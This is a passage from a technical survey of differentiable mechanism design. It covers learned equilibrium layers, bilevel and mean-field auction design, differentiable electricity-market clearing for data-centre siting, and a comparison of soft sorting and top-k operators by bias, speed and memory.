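| Contracts | Correlated | +0.25 | +0.05 | +0.29 |
| Contracts | Coarse | +0.33 | +0.20 | +0.52 |
| Scheduling | Correlated | −0.339 | −0.096 | −0.352 |
| Scheduling | Coarse | −0.211 | −0.050 | −0.077 |
| Inverse | Correlated | 0.056 | 0.175 | 0.133 |
| Inverse | Coarse | 0.043 | 0.071 | 0.028 |

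The learned rules beat the baselines on average in every row, but most of the gain in scheduling disappears under the exact solver. For contracts with correlated equilibria, four fifths of the gain disappears, and only 52 percent of the contracts left the principal no worse off. Thoma and colleagues suspect that the generator learned to exploit the block's errors, and suggest continuing to train the block on the games the generator produces. The contract gains may also be too high, because the formula as printed deducts payments from the baseline too, although nobody is paid there.

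Thoma and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of the block's gradients because, they said, exact gradients are unavailable or take too much computation. The gradients can be inaccurate even when the equilibria are accurate. For example, an error of 0.001 × sin(1000x) never exceeds 0.001, but its slope can reach 1. For small games, they could have solved two nearby games with ECOS and compared the change in equilibrium with the change implied by the block's gradient. The results in the table show only that the gradients were good enough to improve on simple baselines.

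### Non-truthful auctions as a two-level problem

Thoma and colleagues' players know all the payoffs and choose from at most 16 actions, whereas bidders in an auction have private values and can bid any amount. *First-Order Bilevel Optimization for Non-truthful Auction Design* (Ho, Niu and colleagues, 2026) models the auction as a two-level problem. At the upper level, the seller chooses the weights x of an auction network to maximise expected revenue. At the lower level, each bidder i has a small network that turns her value into a bid, and she adjusts its weights y_i to maximise her expected utility. The lower level is solved when the bidders are in a Nash equilibrium y*.

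Implicit differentiation gives the gradient of the upper level, but it requires the matrix J, which describes how each bidder's slope responds to everyone's weights. J consists of second derivatives and grows with the number of bidders. Ho and colleagues avoid computing J by adapting Zhao and colleagues' method for optimisation layers. They solve the bidding game a second time, with δ times the seller's loss added to every bidder's cost, and estimate the gradient from the shift in the equilibrium.

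With several bidders, this simple version can give the wrong answer. Suppose bidder 1 has cost y₁²/2 + y₁y₂/2, bidder 2 has cost y₂²/2 + x × y₂, and the seller's loss is y₁. The equilibrium is y₂ = −x and y₁ = x/2, so the correct slope of the loss in x is 0.5. Adding δ × y₁ to the costs changes y₁ but not y₂, because bidder 2's best choice does not depend on y₁. Since x appears only in bidder 2's cost, the estimated slope is zero. In general, the shift depends on the inverse of J, while the gradient depends on the inverse of the transpose of J, and the two are equal only if the bidders influence one another symmetrically.

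Ho and colleagues correct this with a function φ that compares each bidder's cost at y with her cost after a small extra step of size h away from equilibrium:

φ(y) = (1/h) × Σ [cost_j with y_j moved to y_j + h(y_j − y_j*) − cost_j at y]

In the second game, bidder i's cost is φ minus her original cost plus δ times the seller's loss. This reverses the direction of influence. In the example, bidder 2 now shifts by δ/2 and the estimate is 0.5, apart from a small error due to h. The method needs only first derivatives.

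Ho and colleagues prove that the gradient's error shrinks in proportion to δ and h, and that finding a point where the slope is below a threshold κ takes roughly N²/κ² gradient evaluations for N bidders. That point may not be the best auction. The proof assumes strong monotonicity, which guarantees a single Nash equilibrium, but auctions may have several or none. In the experiments, they therefore start from a first-price auction with honest bids, change the auction in small steps, and start each search for a new equilibrium from the previous one. They prove that this method follows one smooth branch of local equilibria, where no bidder gains from a small change of strategy. But this second proof assumes that every local equilibrium stays stable as the rules change, which is not true of the split equilibria in the scheduling example.

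The learned auction allocates each item with a softmax like RegretNet's, and winners pay their own bids. All three revenue tests had two bidders:

| Setting | Learned auction | Truthful benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One item, both values uniform on [0, 1] | 0.404 | 0.417 (optimal) |
| One item, values uniform on [0, 4/3] and [0, 4/5] | 0.435 | 0.453 (optimal) |
| Two items, all values uniform on [0, 1] | 0.842 | 0.878 (GemNet) |

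The method reached higher revenue in fewer steps than the exact second-order gradient and a gradient-free search, and its backward pass was much faster than the second-order one as the number of bidders grew. The auctions themselves are less impressive, since an ordinary first-price auction with a minimum bid of 0.5 earns the full 0.417 in the first setting, and two such auctions side by side earn 0.833 in the third. The reported revenue is also calculated with the exact maximum in place of the softmax. Unless Ho and colleagues solved the bidding game again for this hard auction, the figures rely on bids meant for the softmax version.

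In these single-item settings, no non-truthful auction could have beaten the optimal truthful one. Ho and colleagues construct a case where one can, with a single bidder whose value is uniform on [0, 1]. She may bid above 1 only if her value is below 2/3. The seller charges 1/3 for a bid above 1 and 2/3 for any other positive bid. This auction earns 1/3 on average, against 1/4 for the best truthful one, because the limit on bids separates high values from low ones. The limit is artificial, and none of the learned auctions had one.

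*Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* (Corecco, Thoma and colleagues, 2025) represents the bidders in an auction with many similar bidders as a distribution of values and bids, so the size of the game no longer depends on the number of bidders. The method simulates 400 rounds in which bidders shift towards more profitable bids, then backpropagates through the rounds. Storing only some of the rounds and recomputing the others cut memory use from 16,960 to 826 megabytes for an auction with 25 selling periods.

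The equilibrium for the distribution of bidders is only approximate for N real bidders, who could gain by deviating, but the gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. With about 100 bidders, simulated revenue was already close to the prediction. The learned auctions earned more than first-price auctions in all three main settings. They never sold more goods than the seller had, because the network outputs a share of the remaining stock.

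### Electricity prices as a layer

A market can also respond to a decision through prices. In many electricity markets, an operator collects offers from generators and chooses the cheapest production that meets demand at every location without overloading a line. The price at a location is the cost of supplying one more unit there, which is the multiplier on that location's supply constraint. A large data centre's demand raises this cost, and so raises the price it pays.

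Mungo, Scholl and Quera-Bofarull (2026), in *Differentiable Electricity-Market Clearing for Gradient-Based Planning*, build this calculation into a planning program. Each forward pass solves the market, and implicit differentiation carries the planner's cost back through the prices. If q is the load at each location and λ the prices, the gradient of the bill is

λ + (change in prices per unit of load) × q

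Suppose a planner has to place 50 megawatts (MW) of load at two sites on separate grids, where electricity costs 30 + 0.4q and 36 + 0.1q dollars per megawatt-hour for a load of q MW. A planner who takes prices as given moves load until the two prices are equal, which puts 22 MW at the first site and 28 MW at the second and gives a bill of $1,940 an hour. The second term of the gradient accounts for how adding load raises the price of the load already at a site. Including it leads to 16 and 34 MW and a bill of $1,922 an hour.

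In the model, a generator's offer price rises continuously with its output, so market prices also change smoothly. If offers rose in steps, prices would stay flat and then jump, and the second term would usually be zero.

Mungo and colleagues compared the gradients with finite differences, solving the market at two slightly different plans and dividing the change in cost by the change in plan. They ran 1,944 checks on artificial networks, some with random connections and others with mostly local ones. Within each group of similar checks, 90 percent of the relative errors were below 0.015 percent, excluding slopes close to zero. The checks were harder near points where a line reaches its limit or a generator moves to another segment of its offer. They found 36 such points and could test 22 on at least one side. Near these points, the errors stayed below 0.03 percent on the random networks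 but reached 33 percent on the local ones. They attribute the 33 percent error to the limits of finite differences in very narrow segments.

They then placed 50 MW of data centres across six candidate sites in one network of each type, with 12 locations, 36 one-hour market conditions and a fixed cost for each site used. The number of sites jumps when one opens or closes, so training replaces it with a smooth count in which a site with share w of the load counts as 1 − exp(−w/τ). Finally, the program drops any site with less than 1 MW and adjusts the rest.

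Six sites allow only 63 combinations, so Mungo and colleagues could compare the learned plans with the best plan for every combination. The learned plans were nearly as good, with a largest gap of 2.3 percent of the cost difference between the best and worst single site in the random network, and 8.5 percent in the local one. Both gaps occurred where the learned plan kept a site that should have closed. With τ = 0.2, the smooth objective counts a site with a tenth of the load as only 0.39 of a site, so training shrinks the site instead of closing it. In the random network, the second site should have closed at a fixed cost of 3.2 percent of the best-to-worst difference, but under the smooth objective it closed only at 4.9 percent.

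Gradients were unnecessary at this size because the program could check every combination. They would matter for bigger networks, which Mungo and colleagues have not yet tested. *Uncertainty-aware Power System Planning via Gradient Descent* (2026) applies the same kind of differentiation to a day-ahead market and the real-time market that follows it.

### If participants respond differently

All these gradients depend on an assumption about how people respond, and can mislead the designer if it is wrong. In the scheduling example, a tax of 0.4 cuts the makespan from 1.50 to 1.33 hours if the players follow the highest-entropy correlated equilibrium. If they choose independently at random, as in the third Nash equilibrium, the same tax raises it to 1.82 hours. Thoma and colleagues point out that their choice of equilibrium is never the most optimistic one for the principal in the contract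 task, but can still be too optimistic. They also note that players who learn from repeated play approach the set of correlated equilibria. The designer still cannot tell from this which equilibrium they will reach. For a fixed set of rules, the designer could use a linear programme to find the worst correlated equilibrium and check it before using the rules.

The standard equilibrium model predicts equal average revenue from first- and second-price auctions, but *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) reports that real second-price auctions often brought in much less. *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (2021) examines publishers that switched from second-price to first-price auctions at different times. Prices jumped immediately after the switch, and after later switches they tended to fall back, which suggests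 that bidders at first lowered their bids too little and then learned. A designer who had trained on equilibrium bids would have mispredicted revenue just after the change.

A learned auction may be harder to adapt to than a first-price auction. Ho and colleagues' bidders know the distribution of their rivals' values and can train against the exact rules for tens of thousands of steps. Real bidders would see only whether they won and what they paid.

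The electricity model keeps generators' offers fixed when the data centres arrive, so it includes no strategic response. A generator behind a congested line could raise its offer once a large customer depends on it, and the planner's bill would then exceed the model's estimate even if every gradient were exact.

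## Choosing an operator: bias, gradient size and running time

Even if participants respond as the designer expects, training depends on the operator that replaces the sort, the matching or the solver. Every such operator trades accuracy against the size of its gradient. Operators also differ in speed, memory use and output. Some return a full table of which ad gets which slot, and others return only a rank for each ad.

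The mechanism narrows the choice of operator. NeuralSort, the soft sort in Deep Neural Auction, orders ads by one score each, which suits an auction where a single score decides both the slot and the price. A Sinkhorn layer takes a separate number for every pair of bidder and item, so it can express preferences that no single ranking captures. *Learning Permutation from Structure Without Supervision* (2026) gives an example of the single score's limitations, in which a network with NeuralSort, trained without correct orders, recovered meaningful orders only on very small problems.

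### SoftSort

Prillo and Eisenschlos (2020), in *SoftSort*, simplified NeuralSort's formula. If s₍ₖ₎ is the k-th largest score, the share of slot k that goes to ad i is

P_ki = exp(−|s₍ₖ₎ − s_i|/τ) / (exp(−|s₍ₖ₎ − s₁|/τ) + … + exp(−|s₍ₖ₎ − sₙ|/τ))

An ad therefore gets a large share of a slot if its score is close to the score that belongs there. For the three ads that illustrated NeuralSort, with scores 3, 1 and 0 and τ = 1, the two operators give:

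| | SoftSort: A, B, C | NeuralSort: A, B, C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slot 1 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.88, 0.12, 0.01 |
| Slot 2 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 |
| Slot 3 | 0.04, 0.26, 0.71 | 0.00, 0.27, 0.73 |

SoftSort's top row is an ordinary softmax of the scores. SoftSort and NeuralSort treat neighbouring scores identically, but NeuralSort penalises distant ones more because its formula also counts the scores in between. As with NeuralSort, the largest entry in each row of SoftSort's output gives the correct order at any temperature, because the score closest to the kth largest score, s₍ₖ₎, is s₍ₖ₎ itself. Both operators fill an n × n table, so their running time grows with n².

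### Projection onto the permutahedron

The permutahedron of a vector is the convex hull of all its orderings, that is, every weighted average of them. For (1, 2) it is the line segment from (1, 2) to (2, 1), and for (1, 2, 3) it is a hexagon. This gives a soft version of ranking:

soft ranks of s = the point in the permutahedron of (1, …, n) closest to −s/τ

The minus sign gives the highest score rank 1. For the same three ads, the soft ranks are:

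| τ | A (score 3) | B (score 1) | C (score 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.17 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 2.17 | 2.67 |

When neighbouring scores are more than τ apart, the soft ranks equal the exact ranks and their slope is zero. At τ = 1.5, A's score is far enough from the others that A gets no gradient, while B and C still do. Soft ranks therefore have flat regions, as sparsemax does and softmax does not. But they are fast to compute, because one sort and one pass that merges neighbours in the wrong order give the exact projection, so the running time grows as n log n.

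The projection returns ranks or sorted values but not each ad's share of each slot. Deep Neural Auction's loss multiplies those shares by what each ad would bring, so it cannot use this operator. *Learning Cascade Ranking as One Network* (2025), which trains several stages of a recommendation system together, rules it out for the same reason. If every ad got the same clicks from a given slot, a designer could project the scores onto the permutahedron of the slots' click counts, such as (200, 100, 0). The result would be each ad's expected clicks, which some lottery over real rankings could always produce.

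### Noise in the solver's input

Berthet, Blondel and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers*, leave the exact solver alone and add random noise to its input. If y*(θ) is the best outcome for the scores θ, the soft outcome is the average

y_ε(θ) = average of y*(θ + εZ) over random draws of Z

For normally distributed noise, its table of slopes is

(1/ε) × average of y*(θ + εZ) × Zᵀ

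To estimate the gradient, the program multiplies each outcome by the noise that produced it, so it never differentiates the solver. Softmax is the special case of choosing one option with noise from the Gumbel distribution. The slope is never zero over a whole region, and the loss in the solver's objective is at most proportional to the noise scale ε. Ranking n ads with M draws takes M sorts, so the running time grows with M × n log n.

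Each draw from a noisy solver is a real outcome, so the average of even a few draws is a lottery over real outcomes. The output layer of the airport auction does not guarantee this. The airport test had only 65 possible schedules, so a noisy solver would have needed little compute.

### Speed and memory

SoftJAX and SoftTorch, which Paulus and colleagues released in March 2026, put most of these operators behind one interface. The libraries use only deterministic methods, with no random noise. The table also includes a soft sorting network, which compares scores in pairs and partially swaps each pair, and DFTopK, which only estimates whether an item is among the top k.

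| Operator | Output | Time for n scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SoftSort, NeuralSort | Table of shares, rows sum to one | n² |
| Sinkhorn, T cycles | Table of shares, rows and columns sum to one | T × n² |
| Permutahedron projection | Ranks or sorted values | n log n |
| Sorting network | Sorted values | n (log n)² |
| Sorting network | Table of shares | n² (log n)² |
| Noisy sort, M draws | Average rank or table of shares | M × n log n |
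| DFTopK | One share per item | n |

Paulus and colleagues timed a soft sort of 4,096 numbers, including its gradient, on a consumer graphics card. The sorting network took 1.0 millisecond, about four times as long as an exact sort. SoftSort took 16 milliseconds, NeuralSort took 37, and the Sinkhorn version was among the slowest. The permutahedron projection needed the least memory, 420 kilobytes, whereas a full table of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers takes 67 megabytes in single precision. SoftJAX can avoid storing that table by working through its rows in chunks, but this does not reduce the number of calculations.

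The ranking of the operators by speed depends on the output required. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) timed them for top-k selection in *Differentiable Fast Top-K Selection for Large-Scale Recommendation*. For 1,000 items, the sorting network took almost 14 seconds, compared with about 5 milliseconds for NeuralSort and 4 for SoftSort, most likely because it had to carry the whole table of shares through every layer of comparisons. For 500 items, slightly more than the 400 candidates in a Taobao auction, every operator except the sorting network and one sparse method took between 4 and 8 milliseconds on a server GPU. At that size, how running time grows with n hardly matters on a GPU. It matters more on a CPU, where NeuralSort took 258 milliseconds and DFTopK 70.

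The temperature τ is harder to compare across operators than speed. The same τ gives different amounts of blur in different operators and for different n, so Paulus and colleagues recommend matching the entropy of the share tables instead. Their libraries can rescale the scores to a fixed range before sorting, which prevents a network from sharpening its own sort by making all its scores larger. Small values of τ can cause very large gradients near ties, which they suggest capping.

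### Conflicting gradients in a soft top-k

We know of no 2025 or 2026 benchmark that compares these operators inside an auction. The closest evidence comes from the stage before the auction, where a platform cuts a large pool of ads to a shortlist. At this stage it matters which ads make the shortlist, but not their order within it. A common method computes a soft sort and adds up the first k rows of the resulting matrix.

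Suppose the shortlist has two places and four ads, A to D, have scores 4, 3, 2 and 1. The platform wants A and B. SoftSort with τ = 1 gives:

| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Place 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Place 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Total | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.10 |

Training is meant to raise the totals of A and B, but each row sums to one, so the two compete for the same place. A small increase in B's score raises B's share of place 1 at a rate of 0.18 and lowers A's at a rate of 0.15. A small increase in A's score raises the wanted ads' combined share of place 1 at a rate of 0.077, but lowers their combined share of place 2 at a rate of 0.053, because it moves A away from the score that belongs there. More than two thirds of the gradient for A therefore cancels out, although A belongs on the shortlist in either place.

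DFTopK drops the places. It puts a threshold halfway between the k-th and the next largest score and gives item i the share

1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − threshold)/τ))

The threshold here is 2.5, and the shares are 0.82, 0.62, 0.38 and 0.18. Raising A's score now raises only A's share, because only the two ads next to the threshold affect other ads' shares. Finding the threshold does not require a full sort, so the average running time grows linearly with n. The shares may not add up to k. If A's score were 10, they would add up to 2.18, so this operator could allocate more places than exist.

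Zhu and colleagues tested the operators on RecFlow, a public dataset from a multi-stage recommendation system, keeping the rest of the training setup the same. They measured how many of the ten right items survived a two-stage selection of 20.

| Operator | Share of right items found | Does each place sum to one? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DFTopK | 0.404 | No |
| SoftSort | 0.399 | Yes |
| LapSum, another threshold method | 0.392 | No |
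| NeuralSort | 0.382 | Yes |
| Sparse top-k, by permutahedron projection | 0.344 | No |
| Sorting network | 0.247 | Yes |

These results do not show that conflicting gradients are the main problem. SoftSort has conflicting gradients and still came second, ahead of two operators without them. Each method ran with one random seed, so the half-point gap between DFTopK and SoftSort could be chance. The temperature in this test was 500, so unless the network's scores were in the hundreds, every share was close to one half and the operator was far from a real top-k.

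The temperature test shows the trade-off between bias and gradient size more clearly. DFTopK found only 10 percent of the right items at τ = 0.0001, 39 percent at τ = 1, and about 40 percent from τ = 100 to τ = 10,000, so too little blur was far more harmful than too much.

The live test compared DFTopK with a NeuralSort baseline for 15 days in an advertising system, with 10 percent of the traffic for each version. With the same training data, DFTopK raised revenue by 0.57 percent and conversions by 0.9 percent, and cut computing time per ad impression by 15 percent. When the team used the saved time to train on more examples, the revenue gain rose to 1.77 percent. About two thirds of that gain came from the extra data, which suggests that speed mattered more than the better gradient. Zhu and colleagues give no margins of error. The test covered only the selection of ads for the later stages,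 so it provides no evidence about prices or truthful bidding.

### Noise and curvature compared

Dalle, Baty and colleagues (2022), in *Learning with Combinatorial Optimization Layers*, built a software package, InferOpt, that can wrap any solver with a linear objective in either of two ways. One adds noise, as Berthet and colleagues do. The other subtracts a smooth convex penalty Ω from the objective:

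soft outcome = the average outcome μ that maximises θ · μ − Ω(μ)

The package finds this point with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which calls the exact solver repeatedly and returns a weighted average of a few exact solutions. It then applies implicit differentiation to the weights. The weights also define a lottery over those exact solutions, so a seller would not need a separate rounding step.

Dalle and colleagues compared training methods on video game maps. A network predicts the cost of crossing each cell of a map, and a path-finding algorithm picks the lowest-cost route. They trained on 80 maps and, on 20 others, measured how much more the chosen routes cost than the best ones.

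- **True costs and best routes known.** A loss designed for this case brought the excess cost almost to zero with two solver calls per gradient.
- **Only the best routes known.** Fenchel–Young losses, whose gradient is the soft outcome minus the target outcome, kept it under 5 percent. Plain squared error did worse.
- **Only the cost of the chosen route known.** The best method, which used noise, reached 7 percent.

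Auction designers usually don't know the best auction and can only measure the revenue of the one they have. Deep Neural Auction adds an auxiliary loss that uses the ideal order of the ads as a target, which provides some of the advantage of training with known solutions.

On a vehicle-scheduling problem, using 20 solver calls per gradient, Dalle and colleagues set the noise level ε to 0.1 for every problem size when they had target solutions. When they had only costs, they set it to 50 for 25 tasks and 300 for 100 tasks, and training was sensitive to the choice.

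Their method for the cost-only case computes the cost of each noisy outcome and then averages the costs. The order matters for auctions because the revenue of an average allocation is not the average revenue. In the one-weight auction described at the start, the average revenue over noisy auctions would include the drop in revenue when B overtakes A, so the gradient could reflect that drop before the weight reached the point where it happens.

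### Memory, bias and variance

The layers with a solver inside need a way to find the gradient, and the methods fail in different ways.

| Method | Memory | Bias | Variance from sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrolled differentiation | Grows with the number of solver steps | Small once the solver has converged | None |
| Implicit differentiation | Final solution and one linear system | None at an exact, regular solution | None |
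| Noisy solver, M draws | Does not grow with solver steps | None for the noisy problem, but that differs from the exact one | Falls as 1/M, can be large for small ε |
| Policy gradient | Sampled outcomes and their rewards | None for the randomised rule | Often large |
| Straight-through | Same as the soft operator | Present, of unknown size | None |

The difference in memory can determine whether a network fits on a GPU. A Sinkhorn layer for 100 bidders and 100 items that runs 50 cycles produces 100 intermediate tables, or 4 megabytes in single precision. For a batch of 4,096 auctions, unrolling would store 16 gigabytes, compared with about 160 megabytes for the final tables alone. The tutorial *Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming* (Tao, Tong and Tan, 2026) presents implicit differentiation as more scalable for this reason. Unrolling is simpler to program, though, and still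 gives a gradient of the unfinished calculation when the solver stops early.

Sampling works with any solver, but the estimates can be very noisy. Suppose A scores 10, B scores 8, and the program adds normal noise with ε = 1 to A's score. A wins unless the noise is below −2, so its average share is 0.977, and the slope of that share with respect to A's score is 0.054. Each draw gives an estimate equal to the noise if A wins and zero if it loses. These estimates average 0.054, but their standard deviation is 0.93, so it takes about 300 draws to reduce the standard error to the size of the slope.

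Subtracting the noise-free outcome from each noisy one leaves the average unchanged, because the noise averages zero, and cuts the standard deviation to 0.36, so 44 draws are enough. MIRT, the page auction that trains by policy gradient, similarly compares each set of pages with the average of the other seven. An inexact solver adds further error to the gradient, and the bound that Dalle and colleagues prove on this error grows as ε shrinks.

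The straight-through method uses the exact operator to compute the result and the soft operator's slope to compute the gradient. Paulus and colleagues describe a problem with it. Suppose an ad appears only if it beats its rival and clears a minimum score. It fails both tests, and its soft probabilities of passing them are 0.3 and 0.2. Applying the method to each test separately gives the ad no gradient, because the product rule multiplies each slope by the exact value of the other test, which is zero. Applying it to both tests together gives a slope of 0.21 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.09 at τ = 1.

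### Returning to the exact operator

After training, the designer usually replaces the soft operator with the exact one, and the effect depends on which soft operator was used. With SoftSort and NeuralSort, the order stays the same and only the shares change. In the three-ad example, A's share of the top slot rises from 0.84 to 1, so weights that were best for the soft auction may not be best for the real one. With a permutahedron projection, nothing changes for ads whose scores are far apart, while ads with close scores move to whole ranks. With DFTopK, the shares become exactly k places.

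With a Sinkhorn layer, the seller has to either solve the matching exactly or draw from a lottery. Solving it exactly or lowering ε at test time can disrupt the learned payments. Proportional fairness has no gap between training and use, since the same programme runs in both.

After training with a noisy solver, the designer can switch the noise off or keep it and draw once. Keeping it preserves the average outcome from training, and in an affine maximiser it also preserves truthfulness if the payments use the same noise. This is because noise that does not depend on the bids acts as a random bonus for each menu entry, so every draw is a truthful auction. With Gumbel noise, each entry wins with probability equal to its softmax share. A seller could therefore run the soft choice truthfully, but would have to train on the payments computed with the noise, not on the softmax averages.

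### The eight cases side by side

The column on truthfulness refers to utility maximisers unless it says otherwise.

| Case | Operator | Constraint guaranteed | How training finds the gradient | Exactly truthful? | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RegretNet | Softmax, or the smaller of two softmaxes | No item sold twice, no payment above the reported value | Backpropagation | No, regret penalty | Synthetic |
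| Sinkhorn matching | Matching with an entropy term | No item sold twice, a set number of items per bidder to within 1 percent | Unrolled differentiation | No, regret penalty | Synthetic |
| Deep Neural Auction | NeuralSort | One ad per slot after the exact sort, score rises with the bid | Backpropagation | For value maximisers in theory, nearly so in tests | Logged data, live traffic |
| Affine maximisers (AMenuNet) | Softmax over a menu | No item sold twice | Backpropagation | Yes | Synthetic |
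| Whole-page auctions: NMA, MIAA | Soft sort or softmax over all layouts | One valid layout per page | Backpropagation | Yes, if click predictions are right | Logged data, live traffic |
| Whole-page auctions: CGA, MIRT | Network that writes pages | One valid layout per page | Policy gradient | CGA no, MIRT yes | CGA logged data and live traffic, MIRT synthetic |
| RPF-Net | Proportional fairness programme | Budgets and demand limits | Implicit differentiation | No, regret penalty | Synthetic |
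| Airport slots (CAGraph) | Product of softmaxes | Slot and airline limits on average, but not always a lottery | Backpropagation | No, and untested after rounding | Synthetic, partly built on public airline data |
| Responses: equilibrium block | Pretrained network | None on the accuracy of the equilibrium | Backpropagation through the frozen network | Not a goal | Synthetic |
| Prices: electricity market | Market-clearing programme | Supply meets demand within line limits | Implicit differentiation | Not a goal, offers stay fixed | Synthetic |
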